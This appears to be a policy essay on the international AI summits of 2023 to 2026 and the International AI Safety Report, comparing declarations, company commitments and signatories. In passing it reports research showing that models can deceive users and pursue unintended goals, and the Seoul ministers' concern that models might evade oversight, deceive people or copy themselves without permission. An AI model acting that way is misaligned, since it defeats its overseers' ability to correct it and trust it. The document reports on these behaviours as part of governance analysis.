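# Rising evidence of frontier AI risk and the AI summits' turn away from it, 2025–2026

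## The AI summits, their scientific report and the claimed mismatch

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern AI. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a different country has hosted each one since. The summits are not based on a treaty and have no permanent secretariat, so each host largely chooses the title, guests and agenda.

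Delegates at the Bletchley summit concentrated on the dangers of the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that people cannot control. By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the main theme was the spread of AI and its use for economic development. Over the same period, scientists and AI developers described growing dangers of the kind discussed at Bletchley. Observers disagree about whether evidence, a legitimate difference of priorities or political interest explains the summits' shift in focus.

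| Summit | Dates | Host | Edition of the scientific report at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | None (commissioned there) |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Interim edition |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | First full edition, January 2025 |
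| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet known |

The meetings also grew. Britain capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. India admitted 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants, describes the result as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. A few weeks before the New Delhi summit, Switzerland announced that it wanted to host the next one, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

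### The scientific report

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries present agreed to support an independent review of what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. He and his writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce new findings, publish before the next summit, and make no policy recommendations. All the later summit hosts (South Korea, France, India and Switzerland) were among the original supporters.

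The result is the *International AI Safety Report* (the Report). Its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the first edition had covered. The summit hosts were widening their agenda at the same time, so some of the gap between the Report and the summits comes from this choice of scope.

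The Seoul summit added voluntary commitments from companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, agreed to adopt safety frameworks for their most advanced systems, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The companies were to present those frameworks in Paris.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Frontier risk is severe harm from such models, mainly through weapons misuse, cyberattack or loss of control. Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out these thresholds and the measures they trigger.

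Biological uplift is how much better a person does at a task relevant to biological weapons with an AI model than with ordinary resources alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, clear definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries. An official using a strict definition and a researcher using a looser one can therefore disagree about whether there is evidence of loss of control while both are telling the truth.

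### The mismatch claim

The claim is that evidence of frontier risk rose while the summits' attention to it fell. Either part could be true without the other, and even if both are true, they don't explain why the agenda changed.

After the Paris summit, Bengio wrote on the social network X that science shows major risks on a timescale that should concern world leaders, and added, "The summit missed this opportunity." *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025) contrasted his remark with three days of speeches in which executives and heads of government had mostly celebrated AI's benefits. Bengio was also judging how governments had received his own report.

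Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, likewise called the summit a "missed opportunity". As evidence of rising risk, he cited the Report's treatment of catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and his company's own research showing that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. But frontier risk was only one of three subjects he wanted at the top of the next agenda. The others were economic disruption and, listed first, keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI. That first priority is in some tension with *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), in which Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre in Brussels blamed the race between the United States and China for the move away from safety.

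Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the Paris declaration a step backwards. In a statement quoted in Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* for Euronews, he added that its weakness had led countries not to sign. This explanation is plausible for Britain, whose spokesperson complained that the text did not deal sufficiently with national security. It does not fit the United States, whose delegation, according to Torchio, objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had earlier called the omission of catastrophic risks from a leaked draft "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

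Two commentaries for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, made the case at greater length. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, wrote that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the discussion of risk. He reported that researchers and companies presented emerging threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that discussion of the Report took place in a back room. As evidence that risk was rising, he cited a run of AI results from the previous three months on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning tests designed to be hard for AI. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet cited rapid gains in capability, developers' own warnings about misuse, and research suggesting that nobody can yet control AI systems reliably. They added that the official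 programme had no place for companies to follow up their Seoul promises.

These writers are good witnesses to what happened in Paris, where several of them were present, but their claim was partly ahead of the evidence. In February 2025 they could cite benchmark results, laboratory findings and a literature review. Several developers decided to release models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, but those decisions mostly came later that year. The claim therefore has to be tested separately for Paris and for New Delhi, where much more evidence was available.

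### Who welcomed the change

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the end of the old agenda. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, had distracted governments from real and urgent dangers. He listed non-experts making chemical or biological weapons first, and included disinformation and new offensive cyber capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks are frontier risks too, so MacCarthy and the critics of Paris disagree mainly about loss of control. His argument does not support a summit that also neglects the other frontier risks.

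An essay republished by eTrade for all, a trade-and-development partnership, called the Paris summit a success because it turned the debate from "speculative" long-term risks to innovation, jobs and the public good. The essay cites no study to support calling those risks speculative. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, asked governments to lead with "science, not science fiction". Her colleague Rob Reich, interviewed alongside her in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), found the demotion of safety especially troubling while capabilities were accelerating. He traced it to three causes, none of them a finding about risk: French industrial ambition, the open-source movement and the shock of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the frontier at a fraction of the usual cost.

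In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch welcomed the entry of AI's environmental cost into international politics. But several other people who work on present harms were dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the final text did not deal adequately with real-world risks and harms. The AI Now Institute's *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* objected to the prominence of military AI, and to treating AI as a tool for sustainability when its infrastructure strains the climate. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who focuses on more distant dangers, also found the discussion of current harms muted. These criticisms suggest that much of the attention taken from distant dangers went to AI's opportunities, and less of it to present harms.

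### Neither evidential nor purely political

A government can accept every finding in the Report and still want a summit about something else, because it values other things or because it speaks for countries that earlier meetings left out. So even if no evidence justified the new agenda, political expediency need not have produced it.

India comes closest to a clear case. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, wrote a foreword to the Report's second edition while his government was preparing a summit on diffusion and development. He called safety and security critical priorities, described global risk management as immature, and tied safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power. He did not deny any of the Report's findings in the foreword. Brookings likewise links the change of focus to a widespread wish to share in AI and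 a fear of being excluded from it. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas also described the Paris text as an expression of shared concerns about human rights, inclusivity, sustainability and work.

A rising risk also does not determine how much of a summit should be devoted to it. That depends on what else is urgent, who attends and whether another forum could address the risk better. Paris had five official themes, one of which was trust in AI. Expanding a summit from one theme to five cuts the original theme to about a fifth of the programme, even if nobody's estimate of the danger has changed. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the danger was growing but advised against steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He feared that doing so would confuse the issues and weaken the results, and he preferred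 separate channels for security risks.

The best argument on the other side is that such channels are lacking. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo whose many co-authors include Bengio, compared three possible scopes before the Paris summit. A summit confined to governing advanced AI could make concentrated progress but might seem preoccupied with the negative. Adding the opportunities of advanced AI would attract more participants and keep the focus on advanced AI. Adding AI issues in general, as France did, would be more inclusive but risk drawing the series into wider disputes such as social media regulation. The memo recommended two tracks, one on advanced AI for a core group of countries and companies and a broader one on the public interest, because no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. If that is right, no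 dedicated forum remains when a host drops the subject.

The wish to broaden the summits also explains why hosts added topics better than it explains why frontier risk lost its place on a longer programme. Alondra Nelson, a member of the Paris summit's steering committee, told leaders at the Élysée that safety versus progress was a false choice, in remarks published as *Three Fallacies* (2025). It can be hard to tell whether a host sincerely prefers a broader agenda or finds it convenient. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned France that it would have to convince others it was not just protecting its own would-be AI champions.

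### Four tests

An agenda is based on evidence if the relevant findings were available when the organisers made their decision, supported that decision and influenced it. Checking this involves four questions.

1. Did organisers cite findings? A host who names a study or an assessment can be held to what it found. Silence is weaker evidence, because officials do not publish all their reasons, and a citation may be decoration.

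2. Did the findings precede the decision? By July 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, France had already moved misuse and loss of control down its list. The Report's interim edition was two months old and the first full edition was still six months away, so nothing new in the January 2025 text can have caused that choice.

3. Did the findings support less attention? A well-designed experiment that found no biological uplift would count in favour. A finding that the size of a risk is uncertain would not, at least not by itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" here: capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so that governments may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Evidence that some other problem deserves more time also differs from evidence that frontier risk deserves less.

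4. Did the agenda move when the evidence moved? Organisers who were following the evidence should have adjusted as it changed between Paris and New Delhi. Some delay is fair. The Report's second edition appeared in the same month as the Indian summit, too late to rebuild a programme around, but much of the research it summarises had been public for months. Switzerland has more time, and in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) the Swiss communications office describes a framework open enough to accommodate new developments.

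## What the summit texts and programmes said about risk, 2023 to February 2026

Each AI summit produced at least one written statement for governments to sign, so comparing those statements is the most direct way to check whether attention to frontier risk fell. A declaration contains only what all its signatories would accept, and one determined objector can keep out a sentence that many other governments want. It also does not record what delegates discussed in private or what their governments do at home, and signatories who leave out a danger are not necessarily denying it. But 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley also signed at New Delhi, so the texts show how the wording acceptable to largely the same governments changed.

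The table covers the seven main texts. "Severe" marks those whose signatories wrote of severe risks without using the word "catastrophic".

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Thresholds | Model testing | The Report | What signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Partly (concern about biotechnology) | Yes | No | Yes | No | To cooperate on frontier risk, support a research network and meet again in 2024 |
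| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | To promote cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | "Severe" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | To work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | "Severe" | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | To publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and to hold back models whose risks stay above the thresholds |
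| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | To keep addressing risks to information integrity, continue work on transparency and start a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Partly (shared benchmarks) | No | Nothing specific; signatories took note of voluntary projects |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes, for languages and cultures | No | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

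The summit texts also mention risk far less after Seoul. "Risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministerial statement, once in the Paris statement nine months later, and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi text also lacks the words "safety", "harm" and "frontier". The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than the earlier two, but not by nearly enough to explain the drop.

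### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing.

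Even this text covered more than frontier AI. It opens with AI's promise for health, education, food security and the climate, and its signatories called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" before turning to advanced models. Later hosts could therefore fairly claim that the summits had addressed development and present harms from the start.

Two of the Bletchley summit's best-known results are not part of its declaration. One is the Report, which ministers reported to the UK Parliament as a separate outcome. The other is an agreement between governments and developers to cooperate on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records this agreement, which includes ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China and India signed the declaration but were not part of the testing agreement.

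The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration, its annex and a longer statement by ministers. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, so the agenda had begun to widen while Britain was still co-chair. They left discussion of specific dangers to the ministers' statement. In the annex, the leaders agreed to use assessments such as the Report to guide their policies "where appropriate".

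The Seoul ministerial statement is the most detailed text on frontier risk that the summit series produced in this period. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Laboratories could test for these behaviours, whereas governments at Bletchley had referred only to "issues of control". The ministers also called for more data on models with advanced "agentic" capabilities, meaning those that let a model pursue tasks independently. The statement had separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, which shows that a summit could cover a broad programme and still address severe risks.

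France and India, the next two hosts, both signed the ministerial statement. China did not.

Sixteen organisations signed the companies' text, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. They included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments set out a sequence for each company to follow:

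1. Assess a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within the thresholds.
4. Continue developing or deploying the model only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, do neither.

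A company could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place, as long as someone could check whether the model had crossed it. The commitments were voluntary, and each company was to choose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". They nevertheless set a deadline, required a publication and included a condition for stopping. No government accepted all three for itself in any of the summit texts.

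### What became of the thresholds

The ministers at Seoul agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the level at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. With agreement on these points, governments could have judged a company's thresholds against a common standard.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had committed to work together on those risks. The ministers themselves said more cautiously that they "plan to collaborate", with the "ambition" of developing proposals for consideration before the Paris summit. They named no one to write the proposals, and no country promised to adopt a threshold.

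The Paris statement contains no proposals, no thresholds and no new date for either. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the draft a few days before the summit, pointed out the omission and found no plan to resume the work later. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both agreed to the task at Seoul, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the omission.

Some officials continued technical work on thresholds for frontier AI, although the leaders' text omitted the subject and the governments' joint promise lapsed. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, organised a panel on these thresholds. It was part of a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, held as a satellite event of the summit.

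### The Paris statement

The Paris statement's only paragraph on safety is 69 words long. In it, the signatories tied AI's benefits to "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity (false or manipulated content), the only kind of risk they named.

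Most of the other undertakings concern access, work and energy. The founding members of a new platform for public-interest AI were to support open digital resources and projects in developing countries. Networks of observatories would study AI's effects on jobs, and the International Energy Agency would track AI's energy use. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, objected that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Both assessments fit the text, because Paris added real work on subjects that earlier summits had barely touched but dropped the testing they had supported.

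The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to an independent scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, which is some evidence that they still wanted scientific advice. But the statement does not mention the Report, whose first full edition had appeared less than two weeks before the summit.

A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) restricts the text to civil uses of AI. This does not explain why the statement does not mention biological weapons. The footnote describes the civilian limit as the approach of previous summits, and the ministers at Seoul were still worried about non-state actors misusing commercially or publicly available models.

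The safety paragraph is the same in the draft of 30 January, the version that officials sent to EU governments on 7 February and the final text. The 7 February version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs noticeably in one sentence about governance, where participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance. In the other two versions, they only took note of discussions in international forums.

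For the mapping, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months, according to Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group's survey covered topics from technical standards to public policy, including safety frameworks. The preparations for Paris were therefore broader than the leaders' statement suggests, and some of their safety material appeared in a separate statement by the group's co-chairs.

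### The Report and the safety frameworks at Paris

The Paris programme formally included safety under the theme of trust in AI. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* lists four other themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. More than 800 people had joined preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, and organisers held about 100 events around the world before the summit.

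The British government, which provided the Report's secretariat, said in a press release that the findings would "inform crucial discussions" at the Paris summit. The programme for one event, included in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, gave Bengio only ten minutes to present the Report, from 5.45 to 5.55 pm. He was to speak after a former French prime minister and before an hour-long panel discussion. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, organised the event with Microsoft, the business association Impact AI and the law firm August Debouzy. A later publication by the think tank (Renaissance Numérique, 2025) confirms that Bengio presented the Report there on the second day of the summit.

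The event was open to serious discussion of AI testing, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer was on the panel. But it was a partner's event outside the leaders' programme, which is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of a back room.

AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, a more sympathetic account, also described the Report as "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's approach to safety, which favoured "tools not rules". That description fits the summit better than the Report, since Bengio and his writers had been told not to make policy recommendations. According to the same account, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain responded to the Report's length with "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read). People at the Paris summit talked about the Report, but it did not shape the official text.

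As Campos and Touzet complained, the main programme had no session on the companies' frameworks either, and the leaders' statement only "notes" the commitments behind those frameworks. More organisations had nevertheless joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, the Friday before the summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Several companies also did what they had promised. By the end of 2025, twelve frontier developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the policies it examined provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

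These frameworks are the best evidence that the work begun at Seoul outlived the change of agenda, but their quality was low. The same assessment gave the median framework a score of about 18%, and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would reach 54%. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had met them. A common standard from governments, of the kind the Seoul ministers had planned, might have addressed that weakness. Instead, each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

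### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised its summit around seven pillars, which it called "chakras". The declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) gives each pillar its own passage and usually links it to a project:

- **Democratising AI resources:** a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources.
- **Economic growth and social good:** a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy.
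- **Secure and trusted AI:** a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, called the Trusted AI Commons.
- **Science:** a network of institutions that use AI in research.
- **Access for social empowerment:** a platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption.
- **Human capital:** principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency:** principles and a guide for energy-efficient systems.

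The pillar on secure and trusted AI is the main evidence against a simple decline in the summits' attention to risk. Security has its own heading, and the passage under it, at about 100 words, is longer than the safety paragraph from Paris. The Trusted AI Commons could also help countries without their own testing institutes, because it would offer benchmarks they could adapt.

The passage is nonetheless very general. Its signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", alongside industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. It is unclear whether "security" means protecting a model from hackers, protecting a country from a model's misuse, or both.

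One sentence in the New Delhi text closely resembles a line from Bletchley. In 2023, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". At New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters may not have worked from the older sentence, but the comparison fairly reflects how the language changed. The New Delhi sentence refers to "aspects" instead of "risks", calls understanding them important instead of urgent, and leaves out actions to address them.

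The signatories also accepted very few obligations. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. Its usual verbs are "recognize" and "take note", and it closes with a commitment to "advancing our shared aspirations". The Bletchley Declaration was also non-binding, but its signatories resolved to pursue a stated programme on frontier risk.

Any bargaining over frontier risk that affected the outcome had taken place by 10 February, nine days before leaders gathered. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from that date, and its passage on security matches the final version word for word. Elsewhere, the drafters corrected slips such as "complimentarily", changed a spelling and a comma, and replaced the blank spaces for signatories with a list. The draft was itself a revised version.

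### The New Delhi company commitments

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy briefing, the participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had signed the safety commitments at Seoul.

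IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the titles of the two commitments. Under "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. Governments could use it to make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, the companies are to publish by the next summit and report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

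Under "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", the companies are to improve how they test models across languages and cultures. The purpose is to make frontier models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Such tests could also improve safety, for example by revealing that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, but the published aim does not require companies to look for this.

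Both commitments address real gaps. Governments have little evidence about how workers use AI, and a model that performs badly in a widely spoken language is of limited use to the people who speak it. But neither commitment mentions severe risks, thresholds or a condition for withholding a model. In Seoul, the summit hosts had asked leading developers to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The new commitments, which did not cancel those made in Seoul, asked developers to measure how their models are used and how well they perform across languages.

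Stuart Russell told Nolan that the existence of any commitments was "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, was less satisfied. He said participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. Brakel's institute campaigns on such risks, so its staff were likely to have many of those conversations. Even so, his account is a reason not to read the declaration as a full record of what participants discussed.

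The Asia Group reports that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and other regions also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi. The network is intended to support safety research and expertise suited to developing countries. Few institutions from those regions had a comparable role at Bletchley. The broader agenda therefore brought new people into safety work, even as governments wrote less about the most severe dangers.

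### Who signed

Published counts of signatories to the New Delhi declaration range from 88 to 92, mainly because countries kept joining. At its release on 21 February, the signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations (the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency), according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). A copy from the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 signatories, including Bangladesh, which joined after the release. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's longer list adds Colombia, for a total of 92 (90 countries and the two organisations).

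The Paris figures are less consistent. The Élysée's first list has 73 numbered entries, but it includes Estonia twice and mixes governments with bodies such as UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. A clearer list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Later additions probably explain the 61 countries in Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.

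On either count, the New Delhi declaration had far more support than the Paris one. Its supporters included the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. China signed both declarations. Including both the United States and China is a diplomatic achievement that a future host could build on. But the declaration is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk, because it names no such risk. The United States and China had also both signed the much more explicit Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

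Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi Declaration is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign the Paris statement. Besides its complaint about national security, the British government had said that the Paris statement lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance", Transformer reported. The New Delhi Declaration is no clearer on global governance, and its passage on security is too general to address the first complaint. Either Britain had further reasons for not signing in Paris, or its priorities had changed by the following year.

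Wider participation may have weakened the wording, because a larger group has more possible objectors. The Seoul ministerial statement had 28 signatories, counting the EU, while New Delhi had more than three times as many, including Russia and Iran. But size cannot be the full explanation. The United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia had all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement despite its mild language.

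Earlier hosts avoided needing wide agreement on every point by issuing more than one text. At Bletchley, Britain obtained a broad declaration from 28 countries and the EU, and a separate statement on testing from a smaller group. South Korea and Britain did the same at Seoul, with different texts for leaders, ministers and companies. France and India could likewise have kept their main declarations broad and invited willing governments to sign a second text on severe risks. The need for wide agreement explains why a declaration with 60 or 90 signatories might omit such risks, but not why neither host produced a second text for the governments that had already agreed at Seoul to work on them.

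## What the International AI Safety Report concluded, 2025 to 2026

Many of the governments that left the Report out of the Paris and New Delhi declarations had helped to produce it. For example, France and India each had a nominee on the panel that reviews its drafts. For the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), France nominated Guillaume Avrin of its national coordination office for AI, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It is therefore hard to believe that the Paris organisers did not know what the Report contained. They may still have found it unpersuasive, or less urgent than other subjects. How reasonable that was depends on what the Report concluded and with how much confidence.

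### How the Report is made

A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, drafts the Report from existing research. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the panel of nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Panel members give technical feedback only and do not endorse any policy. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept, according to Bengio and colleagues. Bengio is ultimately responsible for the Report, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or government.

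The report's senior advisers disagree widely about AI. For the second edition, they included Stuart Russell and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who both take the most extreme risks seriously. They also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology, and Alondra Nelson, who had served on the Paris summit's steering committee. On the most contested questions, the report describes the range of opinion without choosing a side.

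The process is not fully independent of governments and companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the Report cites the British institute's own tests as evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts. Their staff could correct technical mistakes but also had an interest in how the Report described their products.

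### Which governments backed it

Governments back the Report by nominating someone to its panel, which commits them to very little. Thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD did so for the first edition. Greenberg's *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit* named France, China and the United States among the supporters.

Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries and the same three organisations as backers of the second edition. China, France, India, Switzerland and Britain are among them, but the United States is not. Bengio confirmed that the American government, which had commented on earlier versions, declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce, whose name was on the first edition, did not respond to a request for comment.

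The United States declined to support the Report, which assessed frontier risk but made no policy recommendations. American officials may have objected to its content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. But a few weeks after the Report appeared, it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which named no frontier risk, so it was not avoiding every international text on AI.

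The missing American signature had little practical effect. Researchers at American universities and companies still wrote, advised on and reviewed the second edition. Without a published scientific objection, the signature's absence is evidence about American diplomacy but gives little reason to doubt the findings.

### The editions side by side

The Report has appeared in an interim edition, two full editions and two shorter "Key Updates". Bengio introduced the updates because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication, as he explained in the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025).

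| Edition | Reasoning models | Biological weapons | Autonomy and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Appeared before the first reasoning models | No strong evidence that existing systems posed this risk | Experts disagreed, especially about future systems |
| First full edition, January 2025 | A promising new method; test results for OpenAI's o3 came too late for the main text | Some ability to give instructions and solve laboratory problems, but weapons would still take substantial resources and expertise | Broad consensus that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities; opinions about the next several years varied greatly |
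| First update, October 2025 | New training had enabled step-by-step reasoning on more kinds of work | "New challenges" | Longer autonomous operation, with "new challenges" for oversight |
| Second full edition, 3 February 2026 | Mainstream, with large gains in mathematics, coding and science | Several developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Existing systems still lacked the necessary abilities but were improving; opinions on likelihood varied greatly |

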